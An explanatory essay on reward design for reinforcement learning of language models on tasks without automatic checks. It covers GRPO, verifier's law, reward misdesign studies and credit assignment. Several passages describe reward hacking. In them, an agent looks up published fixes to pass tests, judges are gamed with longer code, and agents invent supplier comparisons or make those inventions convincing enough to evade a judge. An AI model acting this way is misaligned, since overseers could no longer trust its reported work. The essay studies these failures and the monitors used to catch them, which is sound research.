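# Designing rewards for tasks that cannot be checked automatically: is the reward harder than the reinforcement learning?

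## How reinforcement learning uses a reward, and what is missing when no check exists

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. The system attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers first developed the method on games and control problems. It is now a standard late stage in training large language models, after they have learned to predict text from a very large body of writing.

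A short program can score the answer to a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, but no such program exists for advice, fiction, or a project that runs for months. For these tasks, someone has to decide what a good result is before any learning can start and, if the work took many steps, which steps helped. Some in the field think these decisions are harder than the learning itself.

### The training loop

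Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing on or off at a given temperature. It is close to random at first, but over many rounds of trial and error, the choices that earned reward become more frequent and the policy becomes sensible.

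With a language model, the policy is the model itself, which chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word) or action based on everything that came before. A trajectory is everything the policy does in one attempt at a task. The reward function turns that attempt into a number, and training searches for the policy whose trajectories earn the highest reward on average. Lambert points out two differences from the thermostat. A language model usually receives one reward for a whole response, while the thermostat receives one at every step. A language model also begins this training with many abilities, so developers usually add a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from where it started.

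Suppose a manager asks an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools, for a written report on whether the company should change its packaging supplier. In about 40 actions, the agent searches the web, opens contracts and price lists, copies figures into a table, runs a calculation, and drafts and revises the report. No one has a correct answer to compare the report with. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output, reads the finished report and gives it a number between 0 and 1.

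A raw score of 0.4 is hard to learn from because it may be a poor result on an easy request or the policy's best ever on a hard one. The algorithm therefore compares the score with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually gets. Brown (2026), in the conference talk *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, defines the advantage as how much better or worse an attempt did than that baseline, possibly with some rescaling. A positive advantage makes the attempt's words and actions more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline makes the updates far less noisy without changing their average direction.

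### GRPO on four reports

Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. An older one, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the value function, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. That second model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is expensive to store and train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. GRPO runs as follows:

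1. The policy makes several attempts at the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; four will do here.
2. The reward function scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. The result is the advantage.
4. It assigns that advantage to every token the policy wrote in the attempt.
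5. It nudges the model's weights so that each token becomes more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. Then the updated policy makes fresh attempts.

Suppose the agent writes four reports for the manager. Report A reads smoothly but recommends the wrong supplier because the agent misread a price table. Reports B and C reach a defensible recommendation on thin evidence. Report D is sound and well supported. The judge model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.218, so report D has an advantage of (0.8 − 0.45) ÷ 0.218, or about +1.61. Report A gets −1.15, and B and C get −0.23 each. The update pushes the policy strongly toward what it did in D, strongly away from what it did in A, and slightly away from what it did in B and C.

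Step 4 is crude because it gives every action in a report the same value, whatever that action contributed. Report D's 40 actions may include a search that returned nothing useful and a paragraph that the agent later deleted. Every word of both receives +1.61, the same as the calculation that settled the question. In report A, the agent may have misread one table and done the other 39 actions competently, but all 40 receive −1.15.

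Step 5 has two built-in limits. The algorithm compares each token's new probability with its probability at the time of the attempt, and it stops pushing once the ratio between them has moved far enough in the desired direction. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model. Both limit the damage that a bad score can do, but neither detects that a score is bad. *Reward Learning*, a set of course notes by Liu, gives the imperfection of learned rewards as a reason for having the drift penalty.

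Some details of the calculation matter more when a judge supplies the scores. The 0.22 comes from dividing by the full number of attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one fewer, another common convention, gives 0.25 and reduces report D's advantage to +1.39. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that affect the quality of the estimate.

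Dividing by the spread at all has a larger effect. If the four scores were 0.44, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46, the top report would receive an advantage of +1.41, nearly as much as report D received for scoring twice as high as the next-best report. A judge model could easily produce differences of a hundredth by chance, unlike a program that checks sums, and GRPO would then amplify that noise into a full-sized update. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which the attempts scored almost alike.

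If all four scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) calls this advantage collapse and says it was the failure that recurred most often. A reward therefore has to separate better attempts from worse ones at the policy's current level of skill, as well as being right on average.

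### One wrong score

Report A is fluent, which is easy to mistake for quality. If the judge model misses the misread table and gives report A 0.9 instead of 0.2, with the other three scores unchanged, the mean rises to 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.23.

| Report | Quality | Original score | Advantage | Score with the error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fluent, wrong supplier | 0.2 | −1.15 | 0.9 | +1.21 |
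| B | defensible, thin | 0.4 | −0.23 | 0.4 | −0.99 |
| C | defensible, thin | 0.4 | −0.23 | 0.4 | −0.99 |
| D | sound, well supported | 0.8 | +1.61 | 0.8 | +0.77 |

The algorithm is unchanged and still works correctly, but it now makes everything in report A more likely, including the misreading of the price table. The damage also spreads to the other reports, because each advantage depends on the whole group. The push on report D falls by half. The push away from reports B and C, which at least pointed to a reasonable supplier, is now more than four times as strong.

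An error that is the same for every report in a group is harmless. If the judge model had scored all four reports 0.1 too high, the mean would also have risen by 0.1 and every advantage would have stayed the same. Random errors mostly average out over many groups. An error tied to a feature the policy can produce, such as a confident tone, is harmful because it skews the advantages in the same direction in group after group.

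*DeepSeekMath* breaks every training method it compares into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm, and observes that the algorithms all "fully TRUST" the reward signal. It also notes that even careful labelling can produce many errors. Roughly 20% of the labels were wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked the individual steps of mathematical solutions. It proposed using an algorithm that is robust to noisy rewards. Such an algorithm could in principle compensate for some of the errors in a poor reward, but it would still need some way to tell that report A's 0.9 was wrong, and nothing in the four scores shows that.

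### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

In a verifiable task, a program can check the result against an answer, a test or a rule. Lambert compares two prompts. The first asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code can extract the final number from the response, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. The second asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. Scoring that response means judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no definitive correct answer to compare it with.

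A check can accept more than one right answer. Many different programs can pass the same tests, for example. Brown adds an example from tool use, where a script compares the final state of a database with the expected state. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It produced the reasoning models that began to appear at the end of 2024, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first to succeed with it. RLVR is attractive because, as Verma notes, a checking program costs almost nothing to run and returns the same score every time.

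A non-verifiable task has no such program, because its quality is a matter of judgement or becomes clear only much later. Developers have mostly turned instead to a judge model or to a reward model, which learns from human preferences to predict which output people would prefer. The supplier report is non-verifiable for both reasons. A specialist could assess its reasoning today, but it may take a year of deliveries to show whether the recommendation was good. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives an example from document search in financial services, where an agent rewrites a user's query before searching. Whether the rewrite is good depends on regulation, the institution's own vocabulary and what the documents mean. Only a subject expert can judge that, the judgement is a matter of degree, and experts don't have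 time to score as many attempts as reinforcement learning needs.

Most real work falls between these extremes. A program could confirm that the supplier report stays under five pages, that its links open and that its columns add up, but not that its recommendation is wise. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks "only partially verifiable". In one of its examples, a prompt requires an answer that has three bullet points, mentions Paris and does not use the word "travel". A response that meets only two of these conditions scores 0 under an all-or-nothing rule and 2/3 under partial credit. Partial credit gives the algorithm more information to learn from, but it also rewards incomplete answers. Rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a judge model marks one by one, extend partial credit to criteria that no program can test.

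Verifiability comes in degrees in another sense too. A program may be able to compute a score exactly while the score captures only part of what anyone wanted. Verma rates the tasks in the book by the size of this gap:

| Task | What the program checks | Gap between check and goal | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | final answer matches | low | the program misreads the answer, or the response breaks off early |
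| Code | tests pass | low to medium | the tests are weak |
| Answering questions by searching | word overlap with a reference answer | medium | imprecise answers still score |
| Filling in a web form | final state, plus points for progress | high | the agent collects progress points |

These ratings are one practitioner's judgement from a modest set of runs, and I would not rely on their exact order. But they rest on a sound distinction between whether a computer can score a task and whether that score matches the task's purpose.

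### The goal and its stand-in

The intended goal is what the people setting a task want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, the manager wants to choose the right supplier. The proxy reward is the measurable substitute used in training, in this case the judge model's score. Nearly every reward is a proxy to some extent, including unit tests. An attempt can raise the proxy reward without serving the intended goal, and training that reinforces such attempts produces reward hacking.

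A single overrated report is only a scoring mistake. It becomes reward hacking when the policy shifts toward such reports, so that scores rise while the recommendations get worse. This requires no intent to deceive, because the update in step 5 raises the probability of whatever scored well, and a smoothly written report that misread a table scored well. Brown warns that the reward curve can therefore rise while the behaviour becomes less useful.

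A proxy can look excellent before training and still fail in use because rewards are, in Liu's words, "optimized, not just predicted". Suppose a judge model agrees with experts on 95 of every 100 ordinary reports, which would be a strong result for a measuring instrument. Training moves the policy toward whatever the judge model scores highest, and scores most exceed quality among the five reports in each hundred that it misjudges. The 95% figure applies only to ordinary reports, and the policy writes fewer of those as training continues.

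Exact scoring offers no protection if the gap is there. Verma trained a search agent using only word overlap with the reference answer as the reward. The agent began flooding its tools with calls and training collapsed, even though a program had computed every reward correctly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research tasks, identifies reward hacking as the common failure in training them and describes a problem that applies directly to the manager's report. A reward function that reads a summary of what the agent did, instead of the record of what ran, can reward work that never happened. For example, a report that claims to have compared six suppliers looks the same even if the agent compared only two.

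### The argument

GRPO's arithmetic fits in a few lines and works the same way whether or not the scores are accurate. This is the basis for the argument that the reward is the bottleneck in reinforcement learning for tasks without a check. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) makes a version of this argument, saying that the effectiveness of such training is "fundamentally governed by reward design". The argument has two parts.

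One part is deciding what counts as a good outcome. Brown says that people can often tell afterwards whether an agent's work was good or bad, yet cannot write a complete scoring rule in advance. The manager may recognise a bad report on sight but be unable to list everything that would make one bad. Training requires that judgement in a form that can score thousands of attempts.

The other part is deciding which actions deserve credit for the outcome. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the classical statement of this credit-assignment problem, in which success or failure may depend on a long sequence of earlier choices and the learner isn't told directly which of them mattered. GRPO credits all of them equally. This can work over enough attempts, because a pointless search will appear in both good and bad reports, and the updates that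 encourage it will roughly cancel those that discourage it. However, each attempt at the supplier report takes 40 actions, so running enough attempts takes a lot of compute.

Checking the steps directly is harder here than in mathematics. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that one can often check whether a line of algebra follows from the line before. But whether a web search was a good action depends on what it returns, and whether asking the user a question was helpful is a matter of opinion.

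People disagree about whether this second part belongs to the reward or to the algorithm. Pan and colleagues place it with the reward. They trace the difficulty to giving one score at the end, and treat scoring each step or token as a different reward design. *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats much the same difficulty as a problem of reinforcement learning methods, and surveys solutions such as re-evaluating actions once the outcome is known.

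Lambert's comparison of two kinds of model shows why both readings are possible. A step-reward model learns from labels on individual steps and estimates whether each step is sound. A value function learns from the rewards earned by the policy's own attempts and estimates how much reward is still to come. If the manager marks the misread price table as an error, that adds a new judgement to the training, which naturally counts as part of the reward. If a value function learns from hundreds of earlier scores that reports tend to go wrong after a certain kind of table, the improvement belongs to the algorithm, because nobody has made a new judgement. If the line is drawn there, every success of value functions on long tasks counts as evidence against the claim that the reward is the hard part.

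## The view that deciding what counts as good is the hardest part

The people who hold this view work in different parts of the field, and none of them sets out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from their writings, it has four premises:

1. Training succeeds to the extent that someone can check the results. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, writes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is".
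2. A check is never the same thing as what people want. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, writes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that any verifier is "only a proxy for human intent, never the intent itself".
3. As Brown says, people can often recognise good work without being able to specify it beforehand.
4. A better learning algorithm cannot make up for a wrong target. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write that a perfect one "is only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing".

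If all four hold, progress on work like the supplier report depends mainly on finding a usable definition of a good report, and less on the choice of learning algorithm.

Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, illustrates the last premise with AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it becomes superhuman at Othello. Swapping the signs makes the same code superhuman at losing.

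### Verifier's law and the supplier report

Wei, an AI researcher, calls the first premise "verifier's law" and lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution takes seconds to check, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and many solutions to the same problem are easy to rank. Which of these properties the supplier report lacks depends partly on who or what checks it.

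| Property | Judge model | Purchasing specialist | A year of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | no | no | partly: a late delivery is a fact, but its importance is not |
| A check takes seconds | yes | no | no |
| Many checks can run at once | yes | no | no: the company can try only one or two suppliers |
| The check tracks quality closely | no: a fluent error can pass | mostly | partly: a strike can spoil a good choice |
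| Ranking many solutions is easy | yes | with effort | no |

Changing the checker does not fix the problem in the first row, because someone still has to decide how many late deliveries to accept in exchange for a cheaper box. The manager may want the lowest price, while the head of production worries about a halted packing line. They could rank the same four reports differently even if both read every figure correctly.

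Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work first, such as writing an answer key or tests. For the supplier report, that work would include settling the disagreement between the manager and the head of production, which proponents of this view consider the hard part.

Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks on which the law could have failed. "Proportional" is a figure of speech, since Wei measures neither quantity. I would treat the law as a good rule of thumb about where training has worked.

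### Three demands on a verifier

The Qwen Team reaches a similar conclusion from work on software. It wants a verifier to be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier is efficient enough to score as many attempts as training needs. A faithful one measures what the user wanted rather than a narrower substitute. A robust one stays accurate on unusual inputs and when a model is being trained to raise its scores.

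Most existing verifiers have two of these properties. Software tests are scalable and fairly robust, but check only a small part of what the user wanted. Judge models are scalable and, in the team's view, faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but too slow and expensive to scale. The team's rating of judge models as faithful seems generous, since a judge can miss a misread price table even when nothing is exploiting the judge.

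Software is a demanding test of this view because it has better automatic checks than most work. The Qwen Team built its training tasks from real changes to public code projects. An agent received a description of a bug and a copy of the project from before the fix. The reward came from tests that failed before the fix and passed after it.

Many of these tasks were unsound. Some descriptions were only a few words long or referred to a private Slack discussion, and some tests required the output to reproduce a typo from the original code. The team had a second agent inspect each project and judge whether the description was clear and whether the tests matched it. Compared with human labels, the agent judged clarity well but was worse at judging whether tests matched descriptions. On that second judgment, its best F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 81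 out of 100. Unsound tasks were much more common among those the model had never solved, so some of the apparent difficulty came from bad specification.

Even when the tasks were sound, the tests checked only the final code, not how the agent had produced it. In 4.32% of attempts the agent retrieved the published solution, and 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. The tests were therefore rewarding the agent for looking up the answer. The team added a behaviour monitor that reads the log of commands, network access and file edits, and penalises known shortcuts. During training, another agent searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and recurring ones went onto the monitor's list.

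| Average over three software benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The bottom row is the sum of the two above it. Honest solutions rose by 20 percentage points with the monitor, although the test results alone would suggest that it made the model worse. The paper's introduction credits the monitor and the task-quality judge together, but these figures compare training with and without the monitor.

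The 0.56% is probably lower than the true rate of remaining cheating. The same monitor penalised shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards, so a shortcut it did not detect would count as an honest solution. Calling these shortcuts cheating is also a judgement about the goal. A working programmer who finds a published fix and applies it may have done the job well. The team objected because it wanted a model that could find faults itself, and no test result could have settled whether that was the right goal.

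The team found similar gaps when it used judge models to score web pages against checklists averaging about 26 items. The judges ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.905, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons. This disagreement matters for GRPO, which learns from differences between individual attempts. When judges saw only code and screenshots, the model being trained learned to write ever longer code to raise its score. Training with a judge that also operated the page in a browser avoided this and led to higher test scores. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves.

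### Recognising success without being able to specify it

In Brown's examples, such as booking a flight or issuing a refund, developers can tell from the record that the agent completed the transaction, but not whether it was the right thing to do for that customer. They also learn what users want from an agent only after releasing it, so a scoring rule that covers every request they planned for may still fail on new ones.

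The Qwen Team adds that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out. Suppose a report recommends a supplier that belongs to the company's main competitor. The manager rejects the recommendation at once, although nobody had thought to list ownership as a criterion. The manager can add ownership to the list, but the list will still be incomplete. Some of a reward's weaknesses appear only when a model trains on it, so Brown treats short training runs as part of designing the reward.

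This premise is weaker than it seems, because a reward model can learn from examples of good and bad work without anyone writing down a rule. Being able to recognize good work may therefore be enough to train one. Mistakes that nobody has seen yet are harder to handle, because the examples will not include them.

Byrnes describes a different gap, between what people object to and what a scoring procedure can detect. In practice, a "negative reward for lying" is the same as a "negative reward for getting caught lying", because the penalty applies only to detected lies. Suppose the judge model deducts 1 point whenever it detects that a report describes a supplier comparison that never took place, and it detects 60% of these inventions. An agent that always invents the comparison loses 0.6 points on average. It can reduce that loss to zero by doing the comparison, or to 0.1 by making its inventions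 convincing enough that the judge detects only 10% of them. Training reinforces both changes, and the second may take less work.

Byrnes writes about future general-purpose AI built around reinforcement learning, and considers it much harder to make safe than today's language models. The point about detection doesn't depend on that forecast. Byrnes wants a research field devoted to reward functions, which would draw partly on how innate drives in the human brain lead to compassion. Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning today will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Knox and colleagues found just four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, on designing a reward when no performance measure is known.

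These counts are good evidence that reward design has been neglected, but weaker evidence that it is hard. Reinforcement learning developed through work on games, where the rules define the score, so textbook authors had little reason to spend a chapter on choosing one.

### Earlier evidence from driving and robotics

Before language models dominated this debate, researchers wrote reward functions by hand for cars, robots and simulated agents. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied 10 of them closely, often writing to their authors for missing details. They devised eight sanity checks, of which failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward and failing any of the last four is a warning.

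| Question | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints on how to drive that could distort the goal? | 13 of 19 papers included such hints, for example a penalty for changing lanes |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway through the trip above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate only reasonable risk? | None of 9 required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
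| Does it encourage an unwanted habit? | No blatant cases; one car stayed in the centre of the track at the cost of a better line |
| Does it omit something important? | Example: a reward for progress that ignores passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | Example: penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover the same damage |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
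| Does the paper fully describe the training problem? | Only 1 of 10 did |

The risk check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Suppose a reward gives 100 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing. If p is the chance of arriving safely, the two choices are equal when 100p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/11, or ten crashes in every eleven trips. Among nine published rewards, the lowest break-even crash rate was about 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk teenagers. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real road standards do not apply.

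The designers may have chosen such mild penalties because a learner that crashes often may respond to a severe one by not moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. If so, some of the rewards described good driving poorly because the designers were also using them to help the car learn.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that these habits extended beyond driving. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many of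 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

One simple, correct reward was 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Most had rated how good each condition seemed in isolation, forgetting that the agent adds up rewards over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which looks like modest credit for partial success, but the best strategy under that participant's reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

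Many rewards also failed when the layout changed. 83% of participants submitted a reward that worked with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% submitted one that worked with them in opposite corners. This fits an earlier proposal in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) to treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, rather than as a complete statement of the goal.

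However, Booth and colleagues told the participants exactly what counted as good. Their study shows that people have trouble turning a known goal into a reward, which is a different problem from deciding on the goal. It also shows that the reward and the algorithm are hard to judge separately. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did. When they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

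Language models now write many of the rewards for simulated robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that these rewards typically far surpass human-written ones, and compares several methods for producing them. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine movements unnatural. The researchers then programmed a robot to hop backwards or rock in place, and it earned a comparable score. The programmed robot had done no learning, so the fault lies in how the benchmark defines walking and crawling. In another simulation, a care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing hard enough to cause severe pain.

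Only two people rated the movements, and both were authors of the paper. They agreed closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). Automation has made rewards easier to write, but people still have to say what they want, and they do not always agree.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric meant to catch such problems before training. It compares a person's preferences among outcomes with the preferences a reward implies. According to the paper, the result will mislead if the person's stated preferences do not match what they really believe.

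### Goals that rewards on single steps cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals cannot be translated into any reward that depends only on the agent's current situation and action, not on what came before. Their extended abstract gives the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

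The same problem can arise in the supplier report. Suppose the report may use euros or dollars but must use one currency throughout. In the price table, euros earn a reward of a and dollars earn b. In the summary, euros earn c and dollars earn d. The two consistent reports earn a + c and b + d, while the two mixed reports earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of the four rewards can make both consistent reports earn more than both mixed ones.

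A reward computed from the whole report avoids the problem, because it can check whether the currencies match. So does a step reward that takes the earlier choice into account when scoring the later one. A language model's context normally contains what it has written so far, so a reward can use that text. The result is a reason not to score steps in isolation, but it doesn't show that finished reports are impossible to score.

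Bowling and colleagues later worked out, in a more general setting, which preferences a reward of this kind can represent (*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). Abel and Ho explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) that the preferences must satisfy five consistency conditions, four from classical utility theory and one about time. A manager who prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A would break one of these conditions, and no set of scores could match all three preferences.

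Abel and colleagues assume that the person setting the task already knows which behaviour is acceptable. Their theorem therefore supports the claim that goals can be hard to express as rewards, but it does not show how hard it is to choose the goal.

### What "hardest" means

The main objection to this view is that "hardest" could mean taking the most labour, costing the most money or limiting final quality the most, and the hardest part may differ for each meaning.

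If "hardest" means the most labour, the view looks doubtful for tasks that can be checked automatically. Verma's practical book on training with such tasks has 163 chapters, and the part on reward design has six. Other chapters also discuss rewards, but much of the book covers unstable training, evaluation and hardware. The book is little evidence of how much labour other tasks take, because a program supplies the score throughout.

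Spending is hard to divide between reward design and reinforcement learning, because testing a reward usually means training a model with it. In one example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight rewards for teaching a simulated robot to press a button. Each required a separate training run of a million steps, and the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. The cost of those eight runs could count toward either activity.

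From here on, "hardest" refers to the limit on final quality, which is the most useful sense of the word. The hardest part is the one that keeps results furthest from the intended goal after a team has improved everything else as far as it can. A part can therefore be the hardest even if it takes little work, as AlphaZero's reversed reward shows.

The Qwen Team's experiment supports the view in this sense, since changing what the reward counted as success raised honest solutions by 20 points. But Verma describes a case that suggests the opposite. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair faults in whole software projects, using tests to supply the reward. The first runs collapsed, and the model still did not learn after Verma made training stable. Verma concluded that the task was beyond a model of that size and turned to learning from a stronger one. The equivalent test for the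 supplier report would be to train the agent with a judge that the manager trusted completely. If the agent still wrote poor reports, the definition of a good report would not be the obstacle.

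## The view that learning from one score at the end is the hardest part

Even a judge that the manager trusted completely would give the supplier report a single score for all 40 actions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, complained about this in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his example, a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, and three of them get it right. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns on the way to the solution. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would go back over the work and decide which parts had gone well.

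The reward in this example is accurate, because the answer key is right every time. People who consider learning from one final score the hardest part of reinforcement learning argue from cases like this, because even an accurate score does not show which actions earned it.

Chenchen Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* makes the fullest case that the problem gets worse as tasks get longer. It covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026. In one set-up it cites, software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, where a turn is one response from the model plus whatever its tools return. DeepSeek's R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on a hard competition problem, in a single turn. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which covers 1,547 papers on long tasks, also found that a single reward becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that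 researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps.

Errors in credit can average out, but this may take many attempts. Suppose all 40 choices in a supplier report affect the score equally and independently. Each choice then accounts for 1/40 of the variation in scores, so its correlation with the score is about 0.16. The standard error of a correlation is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of attempts, so the correlation reaches twice its standard error after about 160 attempts at the same report. With 64 choices, it takes about 256 attempts. For comparison, *DeepSeekMath* made 64 attempts per question.

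In real tasks, a few choices are decisive and many hardly matter. The survey estimates in one passage that the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker over 100 turns, but its statement elsewhere that no universal multiplier exists is safer.

### What credit means

The survey defines credit as a difference in expected final reward between the action taken and an alternative from the same state:

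credit = E[final reward | state, action taken] − E[final reward | state, alternative]

The state is everything that can affect what happens next, including the text so far, the agent's files, and the condition of any websites and databases it uses. The reward is an expected value, written E, because the same action can lead to a good report or a bad one.

Under this definition, an action's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with, on who finishes the task afterwards, and on what scores the result. Opening a contract may be worth a lot to an agent that reads it carefully and nothing to one that skims it. It may also be better than doing nothing but worse than asking the supplier directly.

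### Four ways to get credit from a final score

| Method | How it sets credit | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for every token | Every action gets the advantage of the whole attempt | Useful and useless actions separate over many attempts | Many complete attempts |
| Learned value function | Change in the predicted final score | Predictions are accurate in the situations the policy meets | A second model, often as large as the policy |
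| Replay from a saved state | Difference between final scores after two actions | Software can restore the state | Extra continuations for each action checked |
| Hindsight | How much more likely the action becomes once the outcome is known | The model can tell which actions led to the outcome | An extra scoring pass in some versions |

Like GRPO, most training methods for language models give every token in an attempt the same score, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). This adds no computation to the attempt. But the survey describes an "echo trap" on long tasks, in which agents trained this way settle into repeating the same actions.

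If a value function predicts a final score of 0.45 before the agent opens a price list and 0.60 afterwards, opening the list gets a credit of +0.15. This doesn't require running the task again, but the credit is only as accurate as the predictions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results from earlier work on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 80.4% of tasks when trained using PPO with a value function, and 77.6% when trained using GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed only 54.4% with PPO, compared with 72.8% with GRPO.

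### Replaying one action of the supplier report

In report A, suppose the agent opened the current price list at action 15 and misread it a few actions later. GRPO gave opening the list the same −1.15 as everything else in the report. Replay can test whether action 15 deserved that:

1. Restore the state just before action 15, including the text so far, the table and the open files.
2. Open the current price list again and let the same policy finish the report. Do this four times.
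3. Return to the saved state, use last year's price summary instead, and let the policy finish four more reports.
4. Subtract the second average score from the first.

Suppose the reports that used the current list score 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and those that used last year's summary score 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The averages are 0.6 and 0.3, so opening the current list gets a credit of +0.3. GRPO had discouraged this good action because of a later mistake.

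Learning about one action this way takes a lot of computation. If every report takes 40 actions, each continuation from action 15 takes 26 actions. Eight continuations take 208, more than the number needed for five complete reports. Checking all 40 actions this way would take 6,560 actions, enough for 164 reports.

Four continuations per side may also be too few. If final scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, measuring a difference of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 takes 128 continuations on each side. In *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), Haiyue Zhang compared each of 172 actions from 43 ALFWorld attempts with four alternatives. Zhang ran 16 continuations for every option and then repeated the whole measurement, for a total of 27,520 continuations. In the repeat, only 3 of the 172 actions had an effect clearly different from zero. Most household actions may barely matter, or 16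 continuations may be too few to detect their effects.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by replaying only some actions. Its agent searches, reads passages, checks claims and answers a question, much like the supplier agent. A predictor estimates the credit of every action. The method then replays a random sample of actions and corrects the estimate for each one by its error divided by the probability that the action was chosen for replay.

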